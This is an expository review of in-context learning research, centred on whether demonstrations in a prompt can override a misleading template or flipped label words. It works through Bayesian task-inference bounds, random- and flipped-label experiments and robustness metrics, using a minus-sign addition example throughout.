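# When examples in a prompt fail to override a misleading template

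## What a template is and what it means for examples to override it

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. A language model continues the text of its prompt by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. If the prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with one more English word, the most likely continuation is the French for that word, so the model translates it by continuing the list. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) made the method widely known with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model.

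Each worked example in such a prompt is a demonstration, which consists of an input and its output. N usually denotes the number of demonstrations. The last input, which has no output yet, is the query. Brown and colleagues call a prompt zero-shot if it has no demonstrations, one-shot if it has one and few-shot if it has more. For GPT-3 they typically used between 10 and 100, as many as would fit in its context window of 2,048 tokens. In a footnote they left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one it met in training, and researchers have argued about it since.

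A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab lists four things a model can pick up from a demonstration: what sort of inputs to expect, which outputs are possible, how the text is laid out, and how inputs map to outputs. Only the mapping is the rule, so demonstrations can help a model a good deal without changing the rule it applies.

They also never arrive bare. Something has to mark where an input stops and its output starts, and something usually tells the model what the job is. This wrapping is the template. Zhang, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning*, define it as a pattern P that formats each input, a "verbalizer" V that turns each answer into words, and an optional instruction I. The model then draws its answer y from

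y ∼ p( y | I, P(x₁) V(y₁), …, P(x_N) V(y_N), P(x_query) )

where the x's and y's are the inputs and outputs of the demonstrations. A prompt from Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, has all three parts. The instruction asks the model to classify a review as POS or NEG, the pattern is "Review: … Label:", and POS and NEG are the label words, the words that stand for the possible answers. Someone could swap any of these for something else and leave the reviews themselves alone.

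### A sum with the wrong sign

Now take a prompt whose template and demonstrations disagree:

`1 - 2 = 3; 4 - 5 = 9; 6 - 7 = ?`

This example is lightly adapted from *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), which uses arrows instead of equals signs. The minus sign normally means subtraction, but the outputs in the demonstrations are sums. A model can therefore answer −1 by following the sign or 13 by following the demonstrations, without making an arithmetic error in either case.

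The demonstrations override the template when the model answers 13. Given only "6 - 7 = ?", it would presumably answer −1. The answer the model gives from the template and query alone is its zero-shot prior, and an override is a move away from that prior.

The minus sign is part of the pattern, but Tong and colleagues also count it as an instruction. They use the term for both a sentence at the top of the prompt ("Please subtract the two numbers") and an operator repeated in every line, since in both cases the whole prompt shares one instruction. They separately treat prompts whose instructions vary, for example with a minus sign in one demonstration, "product" in the next and "mod" in the query.

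Two demonstrations don't fully determine the rule. Squaring both numbers and subtracting the first square from the second also gives 3, 9 and 13, because the numbers in each pair are consecutive. So an answer of 13 shows that the model didn't use plain subtraction, but not which rule it used instead.

Such conflicts also occur outside arithmetic. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to read one word as another, such as "mouse" as "letter", and then added a single sentence that used the words the opposite way round. Averaged over 870 word pairs, that sentence reversed which word the model preferred. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, built conversations in which N prewritten assistant turns follow a pattern that conflicts with a user's instruction.

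In a conversation like that, following the demonstrations means disobeying the user, so overriding the template isn't always the right outcome. For the minus-sign prompt, it is right only if the writer wanted addition. If the writer wanted subtraction and got the example outputs wrong, −1 is the helpful answer.

### What stands in the demonstrations' way

A template's layout can cause trouble even when the template contains no false statement. Stripped to numbers and single spaces, the minus-sign prompt reads `1 2 3 4 5 9 6 7`, and a reader can't tell how many numbers make up a demonstration. Webson and Pavlick (2021) tried something similar with language in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and some of their templates joined the two sentences with no other text.

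Label words cause a different difficulty because they already have meanings before any demonstration appears. If the demonstrations mark good reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive" (flipped labels), they have to work against the ordinary meanings of those words, even if the layout is clean and the instruction harmless. The minus-sign prompt hardly raises this problem, since "13" means thirteen under either rule. A model might ignore a wrong operator and still fail with flipped labels, so evidence about one obstacle doesn't necessarily apply to another.

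### Uninformative, irrelevant and misleading templates

Replacing the minus sign with a question mark removes the conflict. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses prompts of this sort, with lines such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and an instruction to work out whether the mark means addition, multiplication or subtraction. Such a template is uninformative because it favours none of the candidate tasks, so the demonstrations supply missing information and have nothing to override.

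An irrelevant template contains text unrelated to the task. Webson and Pavlick put a remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock between their two sentences. Such a template is meant to favour no task either, though only experiments can show whether it is harmless noise to a given model. A misleading template favours a task other than the one the demonstrations show. Some of Webson and Pavlick's misleading templates were far from the right task, asking whether the sentiment was positive. Others were closer, asking whether one sentence could be a paraphrase of the other, a question whose answer sometimes matches the right one by chance.

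Tong and colleagues classify instructions differently. They call an instruction i correct for the true task t* if it is more likely to accompany t* than any other task t, that is, if p(i | t*) > p(i | t) for every t ≠ t*. They count everything else as incorrect, including a missing instruction. If the true task is addition, a question mark and a minus sign are therefore both incorrect. The logarithm of p(i | t) / p(i | t*), with subtraction as t and addition as t*, distinguishes them. The demonstrations have to overcome the instruction only when this value is positive, as it is for a minus sign. The value is zero for a question mark that is equally likely with both tasks, and negative for a plus sign.

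*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) draws a related distinction between how much information a description gives about a task (its specificity) and the probability that it is about the right task (its reliability). A question mark has almost no specificity, while a minus sign has plenty but describes the wrong task in the minus-sign prompt.

A zero-shot test alone can fail to distinguish a vague description from one that is sometimes irrelevant. Nguyen and colleagues study linear regression with five unknown coefficients, and measure a description's value as the number of extra demonstrations that would help an ideal predictor equally. Before the predictor has seen any demonstrations, a sharp description that is irrelevant one time in ten and a vague one that is always relevant are both worth about 4.7 demonstrations. After it has seen 100, the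 sharp description is worth 83.5 extra demonstrations and the vague one 0.45, because the demonstrations give evidence of whether the sharp one applies.

"Adversarial" adds a worst-case choice. Given a set of allowed templates, the adversarial one is whichever makes the model do worst:

worst-case accuracy = minimum, over allowed templates T, of accuracy under T

A model's worst-case score, its minimum over a set of templates, is a way to probe its limits and doesn't assume an attacker. If a model answers a question correctly under 11 of 12 templates, its average on that question is 92% and its worst case is zero. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, built on rewordings of the same request. Even strong models scored much lower on their worst wording, and it was often unpredictable which wording that would be. A set is much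 harsher if it also includes templates that put a minus sign in problems whose answers are sums, and harsher still if it includes templates that give a different wrong instruction with each demonstration. A worst-case score therefore means little unless the reader knows which templates are in the set.

### Three measurements that are easy to confuse

Accuracy on the intended task measures how often answers match what someone wanted, so someone must first decide what that is. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, show how this can go wrong, using prompts without demonstrations. They asked models to do familiar tasks in ways that defeat their usual purpose, such as choosing an incorrect option in a multiple-choice test, but still scored the answers against the ordinary key, so a model that ignored the request looked accurate. The smallest model, with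 0.8 billion parameters, gave the ordinary correct answer on about 96% of the reading-comprehension questions it had already shown it could solve.

Agreement with the demonstrated rule counts answers of 13 as correct, regardless of the intended task. For the minus-sign prompt, agreement and accuracy are the same, since addition is both the intended task and the demonstrated one. They differ when labels are flipped, because researchers usually keep the true labels as the answer key. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) uses this difference to detect overrides. On two-way tasks, a model that follows flipped demonstrations should score well below 50% accuracy, which indicates a successful override.

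Krishna Kumar reports how often answers match the true label, the flipped label and the zero-shot prior. With eight flipped demonstrations on a set of film reviews, 47.4% of the answers from Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct matched the true label and 52.6% matched the flipped one. The paper also relies on a "semantic override rate", which is zero throughout. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which is impossible. It would be zero even for a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly, so the 52.6% is the figure to look at.

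Template sensitivity is how much the answer changes when only the template changes. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, take 30 wordings of a task description, average the model's predicted probabilities over them to get p̄, and compute

S(x) = − Σ p̄(y | x) ln p̄(y | x) / ln C

where the sum runs over the C possible answers. If every wording yields the same definite answer, S is 0; if the answers spread evenly over all C options, it is 1. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, use the standard deviation of accuracy over 12 templates, and found that it depends heavily on the marking. For Google's Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions it was 0.28 when they scored the probabilities of the answer options, and 0.005 when a second model judged whether the written answers were right. Tong and colleagues use a gradient: how far the model's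 output scores would shift under a tiny change in the numerical representation of the instruction.

Any of these values can be low even when every answer is wrong. Suppose we give three models three wordings of the minus-sign prompt.

| Prompt | The adder | The subtracter | The waverer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 - 2 = 3; 4 - 5 = 9; 6 - 7 = ? | 13 | −1 | 13 |
| 1 minus 2 is 3; 4 minus 5 is 9; 6 minus 7 is ? | 13 | −1 | −1 |
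| Subtract. 1, 2 → 3; 4, 5 → 9; 6, 7 → ? | 13 | −1 | 13 |
| Accuracy on addition | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sensitivity S, with two possible answers | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |

The subtracter is perfectly stable but never right. On sensitivity alone, it ties with the adder and beats the waverer, which answers two of the three prompts correctly. So a finding that the template's influence fades as N grows doesn't show which answer the model converges on.

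### Three views of the outcome

Researchers disagree about when a model will get to 13. Tong and colleagues describe the process as task inference, in which the template and each demonstration are all evidence about the task, so enough demonstrations outweigh a wrong instruction shared by the whole prompt. Krishna Kumar holds that demonstrations sharpen what a model would do anyway and that, in models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, they cannot give label words new meanings. Webson and Pavlick found that models often did as well with irrelevant or misleading templates as with good ones, but that performance depended heavily on the choice of label words. This suggests that a template's surface form matters more than its meaning.

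## The view that enough consistent examples win

The task-inference account was first proposed to explain why a language model can continue a list of worked examples when it learned to continue ordinary documents, which look little like such lists. The original question did not involve misleading templates.

### Documents with a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that training on ordinary documents teaches a model to infer a hidden property of the text, such as what kind of document it is. For example, a short biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that recognises a biography early predicts the rest of it better, so next-token training rewards that recognition.

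They call the hidden variable a concept and write it θ. In their simplified version of pretraining, each document starts with a concept drawn at random from a prior p(θ). A hidden Markov model then generates the text by moving between unseen states and emitting a token from each. The concept sets the probabilities of the moves.

Now take a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". On this account its prediction is an average over concepts:

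p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) p(θ | prompt) dθ

Each concept's prediction is weighted by how plausible the concept is given the prompt. If nearly all the weight is on θ*, the concept that the examples share, the weighted average is close to θ*'s prediction. The model then does the task because it has inferred which of its existing concepts applies.

Whether that happens depends on how probable the prompt is under each rival compared with θ*. For a rival θ, let r_N(θ) be the logarithm of the ratio of the prompt's probability under θ to its probability under θ*, divided by the number of demonstrations N. The rival's weight relative to θ* is proportional to exp(N · r_N(θ)). If r_N(θ) converges to a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks towards zero as N grows.

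Xie and colleagues also trained small models on an artificial corpus built this way, with five concepts, 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, up to 64, and with the length of each one. In-context learning failed when they pretrained on a single concept or on random transitions between tokens, which is good evidence that the hidden concepts mattered, at least at this small scale.

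### What each join costs

Worked examples don't follow one another naturally. After "German", a biography would go on to an occupation, and almost never to a line break and "Mahatma Gandhi", as the prompt does. These abrupt transitions make the prompt improbable even under the right concept. They can also lower its probability more under some concepts than others, so a competing concept that makes such transitions less improbable may gain slightly in relative probability at each one.

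The template tokens between demonstrations, which Xie and colleagues call delimiters, don't make the demonstrations independent. In a hidden Markov model, the state at the end of one demonstration affects how the next begins, and a delimiter reveals only that the process is in one of several delimiter states. If the demonstrations were independent, the prompt's probability under a concept would be a product with one factor per demonstration, and standard results about Bayesian inference would apply. Xie and colleagues instead approximate the probability with such a product and allow a bounded error for each demonstration.

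A delimiter can also be a clue to the concept. The paper gives the example of an adversarial delimiter that looks like part of the input, and it limits the problem by assuming that no delimiter is much more likely under one concept than under another.

Their condition for success, which they call distinguishability, is that for every rival θ

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

where the sum runs over the k tokens of one demonstration. KLⱼ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-probability advantage that the prompt's true distribution for token j has over the rival's prediction. Tokens in the input count as well as the output, so a demonstration can rule out a concept before it reaches its answer. The error terms are

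ε_start = log(1/c₈)

ε_delim = 2(log c₂ − log c₁) + log c₄ − log c₃

The constant c₈ is a lower bound on the probability that a document under θ* starts in any given hidden state. The probability of moving to a delimiter state is at least c₁ under θ* and at most c₂ under any rival. The constants c₃ and c₄ bound the probability that a document starts in a delimiter state.

Suppose a rival concept makes the delimiter up to four times as likely as θ* does, and c₃ equals c₄. Then ε_delim is 2 log 4, or log 16. To satisfy the condition, a demonstration must favour the right concept by more than 16 to 1 on average, before counting the start term.

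Both sides of the inequality refer to a single demonstration, and each added demonstration brings its own join, so adding more can't make a failed condition hold. Longer demonstrations can, because the left side grows with k and the right side doesn't. A prompt can fail this sufficient condition and still work, because the error terms are worst-case values. A rival that fails the condition must also resemble the right concept fairly closely, and Xie and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that the remaining error then falls roughly as 1/k.

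Their main theorem holds only in the limit of infinitely many demonstrations and gives no number for a finite prompt. In one version of their artificial corpus, accuracy was lower with a few demonstrations than with none, then recovered as more were added. They suspect the unfamiliar layout distracted the model at first.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, gave the first guarantee for finite prompts. The number of demonstrations a model needs to come within ε of the lowest possible error rate, with probability at least 1 − δ, grows at most polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. Their proof allows for imperfect pretraining and doesn't need hidden Markov models. It assumes that strings on either side of a line break are independent up to a constant factor, and that every token has at least some minimum probability. Without that minimum, a single unnatural transition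 between demonstrations could give the whole prompt a probability of zero.

### Adding the template to the calculation

Neither analysis has a separate term for an instruction. The Stanford AI Lab post suggested treating a task description as a direct observation of the hidden concept, but left that for future work. The analysis by Tong and colleagues does much the same.

They assume a finite set of tasks. Each task t has a prior probability π(t), a distribution of inputs, a rule y = f_t(x) that gives the outputs, and a distribution p(i | t) over the instructions that might accompany it. Given the task, the instruction, the query and the demonstrations are all independent. For a prompt z with one shared instruction, this means

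p(z | t) = p(i | t) · p(x_query | t) · p(x₁, y₁ | t) · … · p(x_N, y_N | t)

Xie and colleagues could only approximate this product. Tong and colleagues assume it holds exactly, so the joins between examples carry no penalty in their model.

Dividing the expression for a rival t by the one for the true task t*, including the priors and taking logarithms gives the log-odds of the rival:

log [p(t | z) / p(t* | z)] = log [π(t) / π(t*)] + log [p(i | t) / p(i | t*)] + log [p(x_query | t) / p(x_query | t*)] − N · K

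The evidence rate, K, is the average over the demonstrations of log [p(x, y | t*) / p(x, y | t)]. The rival's log-odds equal a prior term plus an instruction term plus a query term, minus N times the evidence rate.

In the minus-sign prompt, the rival is subtraction. The prior term reflects how common subtraction was in pretraining compared with addition. The instruction term is positive for a minus sign, and presumably large. The query term depends on whether people tend to subtract numbers like 7 from numbers like 6. Since the answer would be negative, this term may slightly favour addition.

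Only the last term contains N. The minus sign appears in every line, but Tong and colleagues treat it as a single choice copied throughout, so it contributes the same amount at N = 2 and N = 200. The total contribution of the demonstrations grows as more are added, and it eventually outweighs any fixed disadvantage as long as K stays above some positive number.

### A template that favours the wrong task 64 to 1

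Suppose addition and subtraction have equal priors and the query favours neither. The minus sign favours subtraction 64 to 1, and each demonstration favours addition 2 to 1. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure. After N demonstrations, the odds on addition are 2^N to 64. They are even at N = 6, 16 to 1 (a probability of 94.1%) at N = 10, and 32 to 1 (97.0%) at N = 11, so addition passes 95% at the eleventh demonstration.

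The table compares this with a neutral question mark and with a plus sign that favours addition 64 to 1.

| Demonstrations | Probability of addition, minus sign | Question mark | Plus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 50% | 98.5% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 88.9% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 50% | 98.5% | 99.98% |
| 10 | 94.1% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 11 | 97.0% | 99.95% | over 99.99% |

The minus-sign prompt always needs six more demonstrations than the question-mark prompt to reach the same probability. The template changes the odds by a factor of 64 however many demonstrations there are. Its effect on the *probability* fades only because both prompts' probabilities approach 100%, where that factor makes little difference.

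Overcoming a much stronger template takes relatively few extra demonstrations. Doubling the template's strength to 128 to 1 requires one more demonstration, and even a template that favours subtraction about a million to 1 needs only 20 demonstrations to reach even odds. Adding wrong tasks also raises the number only modestly. With 100 wrong tasks, each starting 64 to 1 ahead of the right one, the right task passes 50% at 13 demonstrations and 95% at 17.

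Overriding the template takes far more demonstrations when each one is weak. If each favours addition by only 1.1 to 1, it takes 44 to overcome the original 64-to-1 template and 75 to raise the probability of addition above 95%. The number required grows with the logarithm of the template's strength but is inversely proportional to the evidence rate. Choosing more telling examples will therefore usually help more than softening the template a little.

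### From the log-odds to an exponential bound

Tong and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem. There are positive constants α and β such that, with high probability and for all sufficiently large N,

| p(y_query | z) − p(y_query | x_query, t*) | ≤ β e^(−αN)

The left side is the gap between the probability the ideal predictor assigns to an answer and the probability it would assign if it were given the true task. The proof has three steps.

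The prediction is an average over tasks, so its error is at most the total weight on the wrong tasks. The weight on each wrong task is at most its odds against t*, so it is enough to show that these odds shrink.

Next, the proof splits the odds into a part that depends on the demonstrations and a part that doesn't. By the law of large numbers, the evidence rate for each rival converges to a positive value κ_t, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two tasks' demonstration distributions, so it stays above half that value once N is large enough. Setting α to half the smallest κ_t makes the demonstrations' part at most e^(−αN) for every rival.

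The other part contains the prior, the instruction and the query. Tong and colleagues assume that log p(i | t) changes at a limited rate with the instruction's numerical representation, and that these representations lie in a bounded region. Together, these assumptions give an upper bound, A_max, on how strongly any allowed instruction can favour a wrong task. The constant β is A_max times the number of wrong tasks.

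Replacing one instruction with another therefore changes the probability of an answer by at most 2β e^(−αN). In this sense, the template's influence decays exponentially. The first inequality is more useful here because it also shows that an ideal predictor converges on the true task's answer.

The bound is loose. In the 64-to-1 example, using half the evidence rate gives 64 × 2^(−N/2), which isn't useful until N exceeds 12 and doesn't fall below 5% until N = 21. The exact calculation falls below 5% at N = 11. The bound is looser because it allows for an unlucky run of uninformative demonstrations, whereas every demonstration in the example is equally informative.

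### What the argument assumes

**The true task is among the candidates.** If π(t*) is zero, the prior term is infinite and no number of demonstrations can help. Xie and colleagues saw something similar in their artificial corpus, where in-context learning failed on prompts from concepts absent from pretraining.

The same problem arises if pretraining never pairs the instruction with the true task, so that p(i | t*) is zero. In a follow-up, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) restrict the ordinary Bayesian result to instructions for which this probability is positive. For other instructions, they extend the instruction term smoothly from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one. If the extended term is finite and the instruction is shared, the exponential bound still holds. But they acknowledge that the pretraining data don't determine the extended value, so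 the result depends on the extension they chose.

A minus sign in front of a sum is probably not that extreme, since internet text contains many typing errors and puzzles. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar allowance by giving a description a reliability below 100%.

More examples help only if they distinguish the possible tasks. Addition and the difference of squares fit the minus-sign prompt equally well because they give the same answer for consecutive numbers. If the two tasks are equally likely to produce such pairs, the evidence rate between them is zero, and a thousand more such pairs wouldn't help. This does harm only when the rules give different answers to the query. For 6 and 9, addition gives 15 and the difference of squares gives 45.

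In a more natural example from Tong and colleagues, Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris fit both "capital" and "largest city", while Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul rule out "capital". They also tested the idea by asking models to name a sport for each country. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model got 60.2% right with eight demonstrations that pointed to a distinctive national sport, against 20.2% with eight ambiguous ones. The choice of demonstrations evidently matters a lot, though the comparison doesn't measure the evidence rate or test whether errors fall exponentially.

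Taken literally, their model also makes the minus-sign prompt too easy. Each task has an exact rule, so "1 - 2 = 3" has zero probability under subtraction, and one such demonstration rules subtraction out however strongly the minus sign favours it. Evidence can build up at 2 to 1 only if the rules are less strict, for example if a task produces its label only most of the time. Real models also seem to be less strict, since the effect of a consistently wrong sign faded gradually in Tong and colleagues' own operator experiment.

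The theorem assumes that the demonstrations are consistent, with each drawn independently from the true task. If some favour subtraction 2 to 1 instead, each of those cancels one good demonstration. Adding two of them to eleven good ones leaves the equivalent of nine good ones and lowers the probability of addition from 97% to 89%.

**There are finitely many tasks.** This assumption guarantees that one of the rivals is the hardest to rule out and that its evidence rate is above zero. With a continuous range of tasks, some rivals are arbitrarily close to the true one, so no single α works for all of them. In Nguyen and colleagues' linear regression with d unknown coefficients and very little prior knowledge, the ideal predictor's expected squared error after N demonstrations is d/(N − d − 1). With five coefficients, the error is 1 after 11 demonstrations and 0.05 after 106, which is much slower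 than exponential decay. This may matter little in practice, since rivals that are nearly identical to the true task give nearly identical answers.

An instruction shared by every example counts as evidence only once. If each copy of the minus sign counted separately, every demonstration would add 64-to-1 evidence for subtraction and only 2-to-1 evidence for addition. The odds of addition would then fall by a factor of 32 with each demonstration, and more examples would make the failure more certain.

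Xie and colleagues' error terms work roughly this way, because they count the delimiter again at every join. In the follow-up, Tong and colleagues say that counting a repeated sign only once comes from their assumption about how people produce prompts, not from the Transformer architecture alone. The assumption is reasonable for a sign that somebody pasted into every line, but it doesn't cover a separately chosen wrong instruction in each demonstration, a case their original theorem excludes.

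This view assumes that the model is an ideal Bayesian predictor, because pretraining minimises log-loss and, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the predictor with the lowest log-loss is the Bayesian one. Actual training falls short of this ideal, so for a real model Tong and colleagues add a second term to their bound on the template's influence, equal to twice the average gap between the model and the ideal predictor. The theorem does not guarantee that this term shrinks as N grows.

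Log-loss also constrains a model only on prompts that could occur in pretraining, as the follow-up points out. A long list of sums with minus signs must be rare in pretraining data, so the guarantee is weakest for the kind of prompt at issue.

Even small models trained on the theory's own corpus weren't ideal. In the log-odds formula the demonstrations add up, so their order doesn't matter. Yet when Xie and colleagues reordered the same four demonstrations, accuracy varied by 10 to 40%. The joins might explain some of that variation, but they're unlikely to explain all of it.

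### How large is "sufficiently large"?

The theorem applies once N passes a threshold N₀, but the proof shows only that N₀ exists. N₀ depends on how quickly the average evidence per demonstration stabilizes, and a user can't calculate it for a real prompt. Even beyond N₀, the bound may be too loose to be useful if α is small or β is large. If the template favours the wrong task by 64 to 1 and each demonstration favours the right one by 1.01 to 1, it takes 418 demonstrations to make the right task more likely and 714 to raise its probability above 95%, and few people would write that many.

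A model's answer of −1 after five sums therefore doesn't refute the theory, because in the 64-to-1 example an ideal predictor would still favor subtraction by 2 to 1 at that point. No finite number of demonstrations could refute the theorem as stated, because N₀ could always be larger. To test the account, researchers have to estimate the constants and predict how many demonstrations it will take to change the answer.

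Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) did this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, and their fitted curves have evidence growing more slowly than N. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar model, in which the tipping point is

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−a))

where b is the starting log-odds of the right task, γ is the strength of the evidence and a measures how much its growth slows. With a = 0 this is the ordinary Bayesian calculation, and the 64-to-1 template reaches even odds at 6 demonstrations. With a = 0.5 and the same strength for the first demonstration, it takes 36.

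## The view that examples only select tasks the model already knows

Task inference treats demonstrations as clues to something the model learned in pretraining. A stricter view holds that demonstrations do little more than show what kind of text to expect and which answers are possible. On this view, the model recognises a familiar task and does it the way it learned to in pretraining, even if the demonstrations pair inputs with outputs differently.

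This view rests on how little a few demonstrations can teach. The labels on 16 film reviews, each "positive" or "negative", carry at most 16 bits of information. Telling good reviews from bad ones takes knowledge of thousands of words, and of irony, so a model that can do it after 16 examples must have had nearly all of that ability beforehand. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, suggest that predicting ordinary text already teaches a model to associate a positive review with the word "positive". They think demonstrations, much like instructions, bring out an ability the model has rather than teach it a new meaning for the task.

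On this view, examples can still override a misleading template when the model already knows the task they demonstrate. Addition is as familiar to a language model as subtraction, so the sums in the minus-sign prompt could select addition. Flipped labels are harder to select, because few documents call good films "negative". In the log-odds formula, the flipped task has such a low prior that no realistic number of demonstrations makes up for it.

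### Random labels

To test whether the pairing of inputs and labels matters, Min and colleagues kept the inputs of the 16 demonstrations in each prompt but replaced every label with a random choice from the possible answers. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice data sets and six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. They scored each model with two methods and counted each combination as a separate model, for a total of 12. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the input, and the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable.

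Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Swapping the inputs for sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and with the direct method, using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16. Removing the input–label format removed roughly all the benefit of demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that if learning means capturing how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels, these models don't learn new tasks from a prompt.

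Random labels are a weak test of whether examples can override a template, because they don't demonstrate any rule. Suppose each correctly labelled review favours the ordinary meaning of "positive" 2 to 1, and each wrongly labelled one favours the flipped meaning 2 to 1. With eight of each, the evidence cancels, so an ideal Bayesian predictor relies on its prior. That prior favours the ordinary meaning, so the predictor gives the same answers as if it had ignored the labels.

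Demonstrations with *only* wrong labels are a better test, since on a two-way task they amount to flipped labels. MetaICL, a small model with extra training on prompts full of demonstrations, kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations on classification even when every label was wrong. This supports the recognition view, but it may not generalise, since Min and colleagues suspect that the extra training encouraged MetaICL to rely on easy cues such as format. GPT-J, an ordinary 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 10 points in the same test. On multiple choice, both models did almost as well with wrong answers as with correct ones, but a wrong answer to one multiple-choice question doesn't imply any rule for the next.

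### Where correct labels matter

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that the averages hid large differences between tasks. They varied the percentage of correct labels, s, on 17 classification data sets and fitted a straight line:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · s

In their own set-up the slope β₁ was as high as 0.309, meaning that each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points, and a prompt with only wrong labels would lower it by about 31 points. For individual data sets the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. Where it was under 0.1, the model could usually barely do the task even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower accuracy much. The channel method, used for half of Min and colleagues' 12 models, also made the slope smaller.

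The effect was most extreme on a set of hate-speech posts, where GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between entirely correct and entirely wrong labels. The labels clearly affected its answers, but this doesn't prove that it learned the flipped rule. If nine posts in ten were harmless, a model that always repeated the most common label in its prompt would score 90% with correct labels and 10% with flipped ones. Min and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by scoring classification with macro-F1, which gives each category equal weight.

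In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) repeated the random-label test with every number of demonstrations that would fit in the prompt. They also measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answer, which can fall a long way before the answer changes. When a model could do the task at all, random labels almost always lowered that probability. Their largest model, Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks.

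They suggest four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect. Min and colleagues didn't look at probabilities, mostly stopped at 16 demonstrations, tested only one model above 20 billion parameters, and used some tasks that may have been too hard for the models. Together with Yoo and colleagues' results, this is enough to reject the claim that the pairing hardly matters, but it doesn't settle whether the pairing can override a strong prior.

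### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separate two abilities that ordinary demonstrations mix together. Task recognition uses the inputs and the labels but not which label belongs to which input. If a model relied on recognition alone, its prediction would satisfy

p( y | x_query, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)} ) = p( y | x_query, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ} )

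so shuffling the labels among the demonstrations would change nothing. Task learning means picking up the pairing itself.

They measured recognition with random labels. To measure learning, they replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, removed the instruction, and chose a new mapping for every prompt, because the models tended to associate even "0" with "negative". They ran both tests on 16 data sets with models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

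Even the smallest models showed recognition, which hardly improved with size or more demonstrations. The 350-million-parameter GPT-3 scored about 10 points above chance with eight randomly labelled examples. Learning improved with both, although small models gained almost nothing from extra demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with arbitrary labels as with natural ones. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, later found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

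When the labels are arbitrary and the template is bare, the examples have nothing to override. Pan and colleagues' result shows that examples can give a meaning to a label that has none, which is easier than replacing a meaning it already has. Pan and colleagues also concede that what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition. A model might recognise that the reviews are sorted by sentiment and need only one bit of information from the examples, namely whether "0" or "1" means good.

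A test by Kossen and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this view. Two of them collected private messages they had sent each other and asked models which of the two had written each one. The models may have learned about authorship puzzles in general during pretraining, but they can't have learned how these two people write in private. All but one still did better than guessing, so those models must have learned something from the demonstrations about which messages went with which author.

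### Preferences that persist

Kossen and colleagues also flipped the labels. Large models clearly beat chance on the flipped rule, so they overrode the labels' ordinary meaning on many queries. But they stayed less certain than with ordinary labels, and the gap had levelled off by the time the prompt was full. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped when the prompt had few examples but made no difference after more were added. Arbitrary labels such as A and B were easier to learn than flipped labels and harder than ordinary ones, and it didn't matter which letter stood for "positive".

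They concluded that more demonstrations couldn't remove the effect of pretraining. The plateau does conflict with ideal Bayesian updating, in which uncertainty keeps shrinking as consistent evidence comes in. But the plateau is a weaker result than a failure to override, because a model can give the flipped answer while remaining unsure of it.

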